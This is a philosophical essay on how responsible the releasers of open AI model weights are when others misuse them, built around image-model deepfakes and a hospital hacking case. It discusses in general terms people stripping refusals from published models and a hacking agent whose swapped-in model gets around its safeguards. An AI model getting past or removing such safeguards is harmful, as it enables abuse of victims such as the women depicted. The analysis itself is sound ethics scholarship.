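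Releasers usually have a high degree of control, since companies decide freely whether to publish. Their foresight varies. A wrongdoer's intervention might make a difference on the causal dimension, and Kaiserman tests this with a case much like the bomb at the prison wall, in which a passer-by relights a fuse that has gone out. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if the original fuse had burned down. But his responsibility seems to be reduced to a similar degree if lightning relights the fuse, and lightning cannot bear any share of responsibility. Kaiserman concludes that the bomber is less responsible because his own act was not enough, in the circumstances, to cause the death.

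Hardly any act is enough by itself to cause an outcome. A gunshot, for example, kills only if nothing stops the bullet. Kaiserman treats such facts as background when they are normal, meaning that they are typical, permitted, or a matter of something working as designed. He applies this to people's reactions too. If a passenger jumps from a recklessly driven car in fear for his life and breaks a leg, Kaiserman holds the driver fully responsible because the passenger had no reasonable alternative.

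The former colleague had a reasonable alternative, which was to leave the woman alone. On this account, his choice is a cause of what happened to her and the image company's release is only a contribution, so the company is less than fully responsible, however predictable the misuse. The same reasoning seems to make Stringer less responsible in Testimony than in Lone Killer, since Omar did not have to take revenge. Blomberg would disagree, and so would Zimmerman, who denies that causal contributions come in degrees. Zimmerman suspects that intervening people seem to matter because their acts are often hard to foresee and control. If he is right, another person's choice does not reduce the company's responsibility for misuse that its own testers predicted.

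Even a releaser who deserves no blame may owe the victims an explanation. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people must answer for a harm if they contributed to causing it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they were not at fault. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is blameless, but he would treat the parents with contempt if he called it bad luck and drove on. Kiener applies this to engineers and users involved in self-driving car accidents. His cases contain no deliberate wrongdoer, but it is natural to extend the idea to cases that do. The hospital could reasonably ask the coding company what tests it ran and why it published the weights, and it would not be enough for the company to reply that it didn't carry out the attack.

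### How the wrongdoer wrongs the enabler

The vandal wrongs the careless employee as well as the property owners, and Blomberg's symmetry leaves out the wrong to the employee. According to Bazargan-Forward, the vandal wrongs the employee by making him accountable for the damage, meaning morally liable for it because he bears some responsibility for it.

The asymmetry arises because the vandal acts second, so he can decide whether the employee's mistake will contribute to a theft. Bazargan-Forward imagines the employee watching the vandal on a security camera, at his mercy.

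Bazargan-Forward's argument suggests that the employee can be wronged even if nobody ever makes him pay. In one example, a dealer sells a rifle to an assassin, suspecting that she plans a crime. She aims at a politician but misses and kills a bystander who leaves no estate and no friends with a claim to compensation. Nobody could have prevented the death by harming the dealer after the sale, so in practice he is liable for nothing. But if taking his money would have helped a victim, others would have been entitled to take it. Bazargan-Forward thinks that losing his protection against this is bad for the dealer even if nobody takes advantage of the loss. Many releasers are probably in a similar position, because people harmed by their models often cannot trace the harm to a particular model.

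The extra wrong can affect what others may do to stop the wrongdoer. Suppose they can prevent a harm only by breaking the wrongdoer's wrist, and the harm is slightly too small to justify this by itself. Preventing it would also save the enabler from becoming accountable, and Bazargan-Forward argues that this second benefit can be enough to justify breaking the wrist.

Bazargan-Forward responds to the objection that the enabler could have avoided this by being more careful. He points out that a woman who is mugged when she goes out for ice cream in an area full of muggers could also have stayed at home, but the mugging is no less wrong for that. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the enabler, since the woman endangers only herself. His argument also depends on the enabler rejecting the wrongdoer's purpose. The image company that hoped to humiliate a politician cannot say that its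 users involved it in something it opposed. His account covers only harms that would not have happened without the enabler's act, and some releasers would dispute that their release made that difference.

### Responsibility across a network

On an even broader view, everyone in the chain is responsible. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, discusses harms that arise when many people each do something harmless in itself. He proposes treating everyone whose actions contributed as equally and fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. This default has exceptions, for instance when someone shows that they were not involved.

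Two Dutch Supreme Court cases illustrate the idea. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the court held all three riders responsible, including the two who had been riding legally until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. In 1931 it had held only the owner of the last of four boats responsible for a row that was one boat too wide, because the other three boats could not easily move. After publication, a releaser resembles the owners of those three boats because it cannot easily undo the release, but before publication it could have kept the weights.

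*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) applies Floridi's proposal to people who build AI agents that break into computer systems. Security staff use these agents to test their own defences, and criminals use them to attack other people's systems. The user ordinarily bears primary responsibility, but on Floridi's approach the developers and researchers may also be fully responsible.

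This stretches Floridi's proposal, which he designed for acts that are innocent one by one, because a ransom attack is wrong in itself. He treats responsibility for acts that are already wrong as an ordinary matter of individual ethics, even if it is hard to work out in practice. He also says that he aims to prevent harm rather than to blame people, so his "full responsibility" is a much weaker accusation than Blomberg's. He answers the complaint that the proposal is unfair partly by saying that people who know the rule in advance can take care, but he concedes that the most cautious may take too much. If the rule were applied to open weights, careful developers might stop publishing while careless ones continued.

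The proposal also gives little guidance on how to adjust the default. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* makes this objection with the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist comments in 2016 after talking to Twitter users. One analysis mainly blamed the people who designed and launched Tay, but it is unclear why the users should be much less responsible.

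Happe and colleagues raise the more serious problem that someone can contribute to a harm without having been able to foresee or prevent it. They imagine a developer who builds a hacking agent with the best available safeguards against attacking systems outside its assigned targets. A user later replaces the agent's language model with a more capable one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The developer still contributed to the harm, but blaming them would mean judging their work by knowledge that did not exist when they did it.

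The developer that released the replacement model can less easily use this excuse. It could have tested the model's hacking ability before publishing, and by mid-2026 it had good reason to. Happe and colleagues report that in July 2026 attackers used an open-source agent program to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

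## The view that enabling harm is less than doing it and more than allowing it

Blomberg thinks Stringer is equally to blame whether he kills Mouzone with a gun or with a well-chosen remark to Omar. Many moral philosophers would disagree, because they think it matters how a person is connected to a harm as well as what the person wanted and foresaw. On their view, someone who brings about a harm needs a better justification than someone who fails to stop it. Publishing weights is hard to classify as either. The coding company did more than stand by while the gang attacked the hospital, but it did not carry out the attack.

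### Doing and allowing

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, gives the example of a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. She sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die, so it seems permissible to drive on. Suppose instead that the boulder is blocking her route, and she can only get through in time by pushing it onto the trapped man. She would again save two people and lose one, but pushing the boulder seems wrong. The usual explanation is that pushing it would be doing harm, whereas driving on merely allows harm, and doing harm is harder to justify.

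Some philosophers reject the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds him already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

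Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. The police need less reason than other people do to enter a home without permission, but if they break in for no good reason, the break-in is, if anything, worse than an ordinary burglary. This limits how much the distinction can help a releaser. If publishing a model is not doing harm, its benefits can justify it more easily, but if they don't, Quinn thinks blame depends mostly on motive and expected harm.

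### The cart cases

Much of the debate concerns three cases about a cart. In Push, the cart stands at the top of a hill. Sue pushes it, and it rolls down and injures Bill. In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling, and Sue could stop it by putting a rock in its way but does not. In Remove, the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and Sue takes the rock away.

Philosophers agree that Sue does harm in Push and allows it in Stay Back, but they disagree about Remove. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains how the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland classify it. They ask whether Sue is relevant to the injury because of something she did (relevant action) and whether an intact sequence of events connects what she did to the injury (a complete causal process). Push has both features and Stay Back has neither. Remove has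 only the first, because Sue acted but no complete process runs from her through the cart to Bill. Barry and Øverland call this enabling harm and treat it as a third category.

A complete causal process often involves a transfer of energy, as when Sue shoves the cart, but it can also involve a release of stored energy. Barry and Øverland say that Sue does harm if she pulls out a rock that is holding the cart still at the top of the hill. She also takes away a rock in Remove, but there the cart was already moving.

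On their view, people must give up the most to avoid or repair harm that they do, less for harm that they enable, and least for harm that they merely allow. The reason is that doers and enablers usually "give rise to cost", meaning that someone suffers harm because of their presence or actions. If Sue had not been on the hill, Bill would have been fine in Push and Remove, but the cart would still have hit him in Stay Back. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) imagines the victim complaining, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around". The complaint is weaker when other people would have caused the harm anyway.

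Barry and Øverland treat doing harm as more serious than enabling it because doers have more control over whether harm results. In the case called Remove, for example, taking away a rock hurts nobody unless a cart happens to be coming. This is a weaker reason for leniency toward a releaser, since some misuse of a widely downloaded model is nearly certain.

In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland support this ranking with cases in which a runaway cart is about to crush one of your limbs. You may use a spare rock to protect your limb, even if you could have used it to save a stranger from a second cart. You may not protect your limb by putting the rock where it will crush a stranger's skull. They think you also may not take a rock that is already shielding the stranger, though this is arguably less bad than crushing her. Taking the stranger's rock,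 which enables the harm, therefore seems harder to justify than using the spare one, which only allows it.

Enabling harm also seems easier to justify than doing it. If an obstacle is about to stop a car with one person in it from going over a cliff, they think you may move the obstacle to save two people in another car, but you may not kill one person to save two. Not everyone shares these judgements. Woollard does not find it plainly wrong to take the stranger's rock to save your own limb.

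### How people classify the cases

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether ordinary people recognise enabling as a third category. They ran three studies, each with 240 Americans recruited through MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In their versions of the cases, John is on the hill and Tom gets hurt. They added a fourth case, Interpose, in which John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the cart's way.

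Each case had two versions. In one, John knew Tom would be hurt and could easily have avoided it. In the other, he did not know and nobody could have expected him to. Each participant read one version of one case, and 30 people judged each version in each study. In the first study, they chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second study added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

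| Case | Said "doing" (first study) | Said "enabling" (second study) | Support for compensation (third study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, John knew | 83% | 13% | 6.2 |
| Push, John did not know | 57% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Interpose, John knew | 60% | 53% | 6.0 |
| Interpose, John did not know | 40% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Remove, John knew | 63% | 37% | 5.9 |
| Remove, John did not know | 20% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Stay Back, John knew | 10% | 20% | 4.3 |
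| Stay Back, John did not know | 7% | 17% | 2.6 |

In the first study, answers about Interpose and Remove fell between those about Push and Stay Back, as the researchers had predicted. They also depended heavily on what John knew. Most people said that he did harm by removing the rock when he knew about Tom, but only a fifth said so when he did not know. In the second study, "enabling" was the most common answer for both versions of Remove, but when John knew, it led "doing" by only one response, and "allowing" was close behind.

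The results support the third category less clearly than the researchers suggest. Barry and Øverland hold that someone who pushes the cart does harm regardless of what they knew. Yet more than half the participants chose "enabling" when John pushed the cart without knowing about Tom. Perhaps some people use the word for harm that somebody causes innocently, rather than for a gap in the causal process. The studies also cannot separate the effect of John's knowledge from the effect of the sacrifice needed to avoid the harm, because only the versions in which he knew mention that sacrifice.

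When John knew, people wanted him to pay compensation for enabling harm about as much as for doing it, but when he did not know, they treated enabling like allowing. So they did not consistently place enabling between doing and allowing. If they reason about releasers in the same way, they will expect an image company that read its testers' warnings to compensate victims almost as if it had made the pictures itself. This is a guess, because in these cases nobody deliberately used what John did to hurt Tom.

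### Supplying the means

A releaser gives people something they can use, rather than removing an obstacle such as a rock. Barry and Øverland's definition of enabling covers both, and they discuss arms sales as an example of providing something. A country that sells weapons to a brutal regime enables the regime's violence but does not commit it.

They think enabling of this kind needs an unusually strong justification. They say you may not give a loaded gun to someone you have good reason to suspect will murder an innocent person with it, even if this is the only way to save your own life. But you may let the same person get hold of a gun if you would have to die to prevent it. Barry calls knowingly providing others with the means of doing harm "a particularly problematic way of contributing to harm".

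Barry and Øverland say that the reasons against enabling can become stronger when the harm passes through someone else who acts harmfully. Hart and Honoré would conclude nearly the opposite, since for them the buyer's free choice to kill relieves the seller of responsibility. Barry and Øverland's account still keeps part of this older idea. Nothing physical seems to be missing between the sale of a gun and the shooting, so presumably the buyer's decision makes the causal process incomplete and the seller an enabler rather than a doer. But they use that decision only to classify what the seller did, not to excuse it.

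The comparison with arms fits some releases better than others. An arms exporter knows who the buyer is, and the loaded gun goes to a particular suspect. The coding company has no reason to suspect most of the people who download its model, who use it for ordinary programming. Barry and Øverland say an arms seller had better be sure nobody will use the weapons to do severe harm. Neither a releaser nor a company that sells kitchen knives could meet that standard, so the standard makes sense only for goods that are mainly useful for hurting people.

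The add-on files that people swap on 4chan are also open weights, and many are made to produce sexual pictures of one particular woman. Someone who posts such a file is much more like the person who hands over the loaded gun than the developer of the original image model is.

Arms sales may also wrong people independently of the damage the weapons do. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* argues that a regime's victims can reasonably see the sale as an insult, because it suggests that the seller has callously disregarded their interests. The woman in the image case could feel the same if she learned that the company's managers had read a warning about pictures like hers and published anyway.

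The category of enabling harm is very broad, since it includes both arms dealers and people who move rocks. Barry and Øverland even include someone who ducks a bullet, which then hits the person behind, though they think ducking is usually permissible. So we learn little about how hard a release is to justify by calling it "enabling". Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin draw finer distinctions with their formula for degrees of complicity.

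### Rival accounts of enabling

Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate in 1967, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the person's role in a harmful sequence of events. On her account, a person does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have ended. A person allows harm by failing to stop the sequence, or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. Foot called removing the obstacle "enabling", so on the usual reading of her work, enabling is a way of allowing harm.

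Samuel Rickless defends this view. In one supporting case, a doctor unplugs a patient from a respirator to save five others, which looks like allowing the first patient to die. In a harder case from Jeff McMahan, a person jumps from a burning building towards a safety net that a firefighter has set up, and the jumper's enemy pulls the net away. This looks like killing. Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five other people would merely be allowing a death.

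If release is enabling in this sense, the coding company had no stronger duty to the hospital than a bystander who could have stopped the attack. But Foot and Rickless had in mind people who remove obstacles, not people who supply weapons. One could call the gang's lack of a good hacking tool an obstacle that the company removed. By the same reasoning, someone who hands a gun to a would-be murderer only removes the obstacle of his being unarmed. Handing him the gun would then be no worse than failing to take it away from him, which is very hard to believe.

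McMahan thinks that removing a barrier to harm sometimes does harm and sometimes merely allows it. A firefighter who moves his own net to catch two other people merely allows the death of the person it would have caught, but an enemy who removes the net does harm. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, McMahan counts a removal as allowing only if the person who removes the barrier also provided it, and the barrier either is not yet in operation or needs more help from that person to keep working. Otherwise, the victim was already safe, and removing the barrier is doing harm.

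The firefighter has better motives than the enemy, which might explain why people judge them differently. So the survey gives a pair of cases with the same motive. A man needs a net to save his wife from another burning building. It seems permissible for him to take his own net, even though somebody else is about to land in it, but not to take a net that belongs to the person falling.

Woollard makes ownership central. She agrees that doing harm requires an intact sequence from the act to the harm, but denies that the sequence has to involve energy. Registering a marriage or sending money through online banking can be part of such a sequence. The absence of a barrier can also be part of it if the barrier belonged to the victim.

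In Woollard's example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car will stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard says that Bob did harm if the car was Victor's. If it was Bob's own car, he enabled harm, which she counts as a form of allowing harm, although it is harder to justify than standing by. If a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once, Woollard thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

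Barry replies that Bob enables harm in both cases, and that taking Victor's car is worse because it also violates his property rights. He thinks a distinction meant to help with moral questions should not depend on first settling moral questions about property. This is a reasonable objection to Woollard's definition, but it doesn't affect her practical point, because both philosophers think it matters whose barrier Bob removed.

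In *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues that reliance matters too. If people act on a reasonable belief that a barrier will stay in place, or that someone will put one there, enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

### Safeguards as barriers

The image company might say that it only failed to build a barrier, since it never filtered nudity out of its training data, and that sounds like Stay Back. This defence is possible because, as Woollard points out, Barry and Øverland do not explain in their first test how to pick out the relevant fact about a person's behaviour. The company is relevant to the pictures through both an act, publishing the model, and an omission, not filtering the data.

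The relevant conduct seems to be publishing the model rather than failing to filter it, because an unfiltered model that stayed on the company's computers would not have helped the former colleague. The missing filter makes the release more dangerous, but the release is still an act, just as pushing a cart down a hill is an act even if the cart has no brakes.

If the company first offers the model through an app that filters out requests for nudes of real people, and then publishes the weights without the filter, it looks more like someone who removes a barrier. McMahan's rule seems to favour the company, because it provided the filter and has to keep running it. Woollard's account also seems to favour it, since the filter is the company's own property, like Bob's car. Barry and Øverland would still call the release enabling, and ask whether the company knowingly gave people the means to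 do harm.

Owning the filter is a poor excuse in this case, though, because the filter protected women from the company's own model, whereas Bob had nothing to do with the boulder. A zoo that takes down the fence around its tigers cannot defend itself by saying that it owned the fence. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* offers an interpretation of Foot that supports this, on which a person allows harm only if the harmful sequence is suitably independent of what that person does. Although the former colleague's spite was independent of the company, he used the company's model to do the harm.

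The accounts disagree more sharply about an adapter who trains the refusals out of the published model and posts the result. McMahan's rule suggests that removing the refusals is doing harm, because the adapter did not provide them and they were working without anyone's help. On Woollard's account, the adapter enables harm if the victims had no claim to the refusals, and they probably had none, since the refusals were part of a file on the adapter's own computer. Foot and Rickless would count removing the refusals as allowing harm, but the adapter also supplies a means of doing harm by posting the altered model.

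No barrier in the image case clearly belonged to the woman. Before such models existed, she was protected because few people could make a convincing fake, but nobody has a right that other people remain unskilled. She may have relied on this protection when she put photographs of herself online, which gives Lippert-Rasmussen's point some force, but she had probably never heard of the company or its filter. Women whose intimate pictures were used as training data without their agreement have a better claim, because the company took something of theirs to build the model. That is more like driving off in Victor's car than in Bob's.

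These disagreements matter less when prevention is cheap. Barry and Øverland think that even a bystander must make modest sacrifices to help people in severe need. If the image company could have spent a small sum to make its model bad at generating nudes, it should probably have done so whether the release counts as doing, enabling or allowing harm. The classification matters more when the woman later asks for compensation. If enabling is no worse than allowing, the company owes her little more than any other bystander does, whereas on Barry and Øverland's view it owes her considerably more. The classification also matters more in the hacking case, where the coding company could have made its model safer only by making it less useful to the programmers who repair flaws.

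## The view that the releaser is an accomplice, to a degree

Sue enables Bill's injury when she takes the rock away, even if nobody else has done anything wrong, but complicity requires a wrongdoer. An accomplice shares in another person's wrong, such as humiliating a woman or extorting money from a hospital, and does more than make an injury more likely. Complicity also depends on the helper's attitude. A locksmith who teaches an evening class enables a burglary if a student later uses the lessons to break into a house. He is hardly the burglar's accomplice if he had no idea what the student was planning, but he probably is if he knew, and it is worse if he hoped for it.

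Most releasers would reject any comparison with a getaway driver. The charge is more plausible if complicity comes in degrees.

### Lepora and Goodin's four factors

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a formula for degrees of complicity. The book draws partly on experience of emergency medical work in war zones. One of its main cases is the aid organisations that worked in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by people who had carried out the genocide. The aid workers did not share the killers' aims, but some of their help benefited the killers.

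The threshold for complicity is low on this account. A person is complicit if they voluntarily do something that contributes to another person's wrong, and they know, or could and should have known, that it contributes and that the other person's act is wrong. They don't have to want the wrong to happen. Lepora and Goodin think that if you give Sam a match knowing he will use it to kill someone, it is no defence that you only intended to give him a match.

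Above the threshold, blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility is a factor in both halves of Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame, so a helper with no responsibility bears no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, for example, is blameless, though Lepora and Goodin still call the teller complicit, using the word more broadly than usual. Shared purpose adds to blame separately, so a releaser who dislikes what users do can still be to blame, though less than one who approves.

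The badness factor concerns how bad the wrong is, not how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. For the same reason, the image company can't reduce its blame by pointing out that the person who "undressed" a classmate was only 13.

How much a helper contributes to a wrong depends on several factors, including how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm in the chain of causes, and whether the helper could take it back. For releasers, some of these factors suggest a larger contribution and others a smaller one. The image model was essential to the pictures people made with it, and the company cannot withdraw it, but the company is several steps away from the victim.

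The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation. Shared purpose has no unit of measurement. Taken literally, the formula also leaves the badness of the wrong out of the shared-purpose half, so approving of a shoplifter would add as much blame as approving of a murderer.

It is also unclear how to apply the formula to a single act that contributes to thousands of wrongs. Adding up the company's blame for each picture could make the releaser of a popular model far more blameworthy than the former colleague, just because many people used the model. Considering only the worst picture would ignore the number of victims. It seems more reasonable to treat the release as one decision and judge it by all the misuse the company should have expected.

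Lepora and Goodin think complicity can be wrong in one respect and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Their formula gives "pro tanto" blame, meaning blame as far as this one consideration goes. A defender of the coding company could therefore accept that it was complicit in the hospital attack and still argue that it was right to publish.

Others would consider justification before deciding whether someone is an accomplice. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, asks whether complicity can ever be justified or is unjustified by definition, and he favours settling at least some questions of justification first. Hajdin (2024), who writes about corporations that do business with states and armed groups accused of atrocities, would also weigh the social benefits of the help in deciding whether it counts as complicity.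 When a release is clearly justified, the disagreement is mostly about words. Still, Lepora and Goodin's wording has some merit, because a company that admits it contributed to an attack has a reason to look for a safer way of providing the same benefit, which it would lack if it thought it had contributed to nothing bad.

### Does an accomplice have to join in?

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, starts from a more demanding principle. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes him as holding that people are accountable for what others do when they "intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause". This applies regardless of how much difference their own part makes. Participating means acting with the intention of doing one's part in something collective. Kutz's example is a picnic for which one person buys the wine and another buys the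 cheese.

The principle is meant for wrongs so large that no individual's part seems to matter. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about one of his talks, describes cases in which a group does something terrible and each member can truthfully say that it would have happened without them. An airman who took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945 could have said this, but Kutz holds him accountable because he meant to take part.

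By this test, the coding company is not an accomplice to the attack on the hospital, because it was not trying to act with the gang. Kutz's book also discusses people who make a wrong easier without participating, but his principle does not cover them.

The image company that wanted users to humiliate a politician is different, even though the users never heard of its plan. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) describes Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, Larkin decided to stand guard outside without telling them. The court found that he arrived after the burglary was over. Kutz thinks Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had come in time, so one person can join in a wrong without the other's knowledge.

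The principle also applies to people inside a company. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his employer puts some of them in land mines. Kutz considers him complicit, even if he dislikes this use, because he keeps working with the company. An engineer at the image company who read the testers' warnings and then prepared the weights for publication could likewise be complicit in a reckless release, even if she thought of her job as just packaging files.

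Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz fails to distinguish participating from contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and people can contribute to wrongs in the same way. This seems right. Kaiserman imagines a gun trader who sells a gun to a man she knows is planning a murder, without caring whether the victim lives or dies. She hasn't joined his plan, but most people would call her complicit. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson 2013) proposes extending Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly, though this would still leave out a releaser who knows about misuse and takes no part in it.

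### Does the help have to make a difference?

Gardner disagrees with Kutz about causation. He holds that accomplices do make a difference, but through the wrongdoer. If a client pays a hitman, the payment causes the killing, but only the hitman is the killer. The client is responsible for getting him to kill. Likewise, the coding company did not attack the hospital, but it is responsible for its own act of publishing the model.

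Suppose the gang downloaded the model as a backup and then broke in using other software. Gardner holds that help with no effect on the wrongdoer is only a failed attempt to help, which may be wrong but is not complicity. Kutz thinks unused help can be enough for complicity, as when someone hands killers a spare rifle in case theirs jam, and none do. Lepora and Goodin also count help that could have contributed, and exclude only acts that could never have made a difference.

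Gardner and Kutz would reach much the same verdict on an ordinary releaser whose model went unused in an attack. Gardner would say that the company contributed nothing to the attack, and Kutz that it never joined in. They would disagree about someone who strips a model's refusals and posts it specifically to help extortionists, who download it but never need it. Kutz could call that person an accomplice to the extortion, whereas Gardner would say that the person tried to be one.

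### Doing without accomplices

In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) doubts that most cases need a separate idea of complicity. Like Blomberg, he compares killing directly with killing through someone else. He argues that I am liable on the same basis whether I ask a friend to kill an enemy or build a machine to do it, because either way I culpably cause the death. Gardner could reply that only the friend does the killing. Bazargan-Forward regards this as a point about the word "killing". Similarly, he thinks paying someone to tell a lie is morally equivalent to lying, even though it isn't lying.

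Bazargan-Forward reserves complicity for cases where one person acts on another's behalf. Suppose hundreds of criminals donate to a fund for hiring an assassin and raise far more than the assassin charges. No single donation made any difference, yet all the donors seem liable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward argues that this is because a person can authorise someone else to act for them, and so be liable for what that person does. Forum users who pooled their money to commission an add-on file of a particular woman would be in the donors' position. An ordinary releaser authorises nobody to misuse its model. If it is liable, it is liable in the same way as the employee who left the keys in the bulldozer.

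Kaiserman would abolish the category of accomplice, at least in criminal law. He objects that the law treats complicity as all or nothing, and cites a 1925 Alabama decision under which a person who took a bootlegger his lunch so that he could keep working was guilty of manufacturing liquor. He also objects to making a helper's guilt depend on the main offender's. If I hand you a loaded gun, swear that it contains blanks and encourage you to frighten someone with it, you may kill them without committing murder. I then cannot be an accomplice to murder, although I am more to blame than you are. His most fundamental objection is that nobody should be convicted of a crime that someone else committed.

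Kaiserman proposes replacing complicity with partial responsibility for the harm itself. The size of a person's share depends on how much they contributed causally to the harm. He measures an event's contribution by dividing the probability of the harm given that event by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the events that jointly caused the harm.

Suppose the coding company's model and a password sold by a dishonest employee together made the attack on the hospital possible. If hacking tools are plentiful and passwords scarce, the chance of an attack might be 10% given the release and 90% given the sale of the password (these figures are invented). The release's share is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. If passwords were plentiful and capable models scarce, the figures could be reversed, and the release's share would be 90%. A releaser therefore contributes less if criminals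 could easily get most of what its model offers from other sources.

The shares in this calculation always add up to 100%, so it seems to divide responsibility like a pie, which Kaiserman told people to stop doing. He can reply that the gang is fully responsible whatever the helpers' shares, because its attack was enough to cause the harm by itself. But the company and the dishonest employee would still be dividing a fixed amount between them, and it is strange that each would be less responsible if the gang had needed a third helper.

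Partial responsibility covers some cases that complicity does not. For example, a user might make a sexual picture believing that the woman in it is computer-generated, while the app's maker knows that the model reproduces real people. The user may have done nothing wrong, in which case there is no wrong for the maker to be complicit in, but the maker is still partly responsible for the harm.

The idea leaves out the link to someone else's wrong. Kaiserman thinks it makes no moral difference whether a contribution passes through another person. But the woman in the image case could reasonably feel worse about a company that equipped a man who wanted to humiliate her than about one whose software exposed her photographs by accident, even if both companies took the same risk.

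### Knowing that someone will misuse the model

Most of the helpers in these examples know whom they are helping. The gun trader knows the buyer and the intended victim. A releaser knows that somebody will misuse the model, but not who, when or against whom.

One answer is that complicity therefore doesn't apply. Kadish describes the legal rule as requiring a helper to intend to assist a particular crime. Moral reasons support a similar limit. An accomplice's attitude to the wrong matters, and it is hard to have much of an attitude to a wrong one cannot identify. Without some limit, anyone who sells knives or rents out vans would be an accomplice to many crimes. The phrase "could and should have known" doesn't make the image company complicit either, because Lepora and Goodin apply it only to things a person could have found out, and the company could not have learned from any amount of testing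 that this man would target this woman.

The other answer is that knowing the kind of wrong is enough. Suppose a man posts a list of houses whose owners are on holiday to a forum for burglars. He doesn't know which burglar will use the list, which house they will choose or when, but he is surely still an accomplice to the burglaries that follow. Kutz's engineer doesn't know whom the land mines will injure either, so even an account based on participation need not require an accomplice to know who the victim will be.

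This second answer is more convincing, but it does not make all suppliers equally complicit, because they know different things about their users. The man with the list knows that nearly everyone who reads it is looking for a house to rob, while a knife seller knows that nearly all customers are going to chop vegetables. Someone who posts an add-on file for making sexual pictures of a named woman is like the man with the list, and a company that publishes a general-purpose coding model is much more like the knife seller.

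The image company is somewhere between them. Most of its users may be harmless, but its own testers told the managers what kind of wrong to expect and who would suffer from it. The woman can say that the company went ahead with the release knowing somebody would do this to women like her, even if she cannot say it knew what her colleague would do.

### Four actors compared

The table ranks four contributors to the same sort of picture on each factor, from 1 (most) to 4 (least). One company publishes an image model with safeguards. Another publishes one without them. Someone else strips the safeguards from the first company's model and republishes it. A website makes money by hosting models that people have built for abuse. Contribution has two rows because its parts rank the contributors differently.

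| Factor | Releaser with safeguards | Releaser without safeguards | Person who strips safeguards | Host that profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Responsibility (choice and knowledge) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution: how essential | Joint 2 | 1 | Joint 2 | 4 |
| Contribution: how close to the harm | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared purpose | Joint 3 | Joint 3 | 2 | 1 |

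All four act freely, so their ranking in responsibility depends on what they know. The host knows the most, since it can read the file descriptions and see which files sell. A releaser with safeguards has some reason to expect less misuse, but how much depends on the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data protects more robustly against misuse. A company that relies on refusals it knows people can remove in an afternoon has reason to expect nearly as much misuse as a company with no safeguards.

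The releaser that added no safeguards made the most essential contribution, because it supplied the whole ability ready to use. It also can't claim that nothing could be done. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) calls open models a key driver of sexual images made without consent, but argues that developers could substantially reduce the abuse without a ban on powerful open models.

The person who strips a model's safeguards is the hardest to rank. *Video Deepfake Abuse* points out that models for adult content could have consensual uses, and someone who removes refusals for that reason shares little of the abuser's purpose. Someone who advertises the result for undressing classmates shares much of it, and would be more of an accomplice than the host. How much either contributed depends on how hard the safeguards were to remove. If any user could have removed them, republishing the model only saved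 users some effort.

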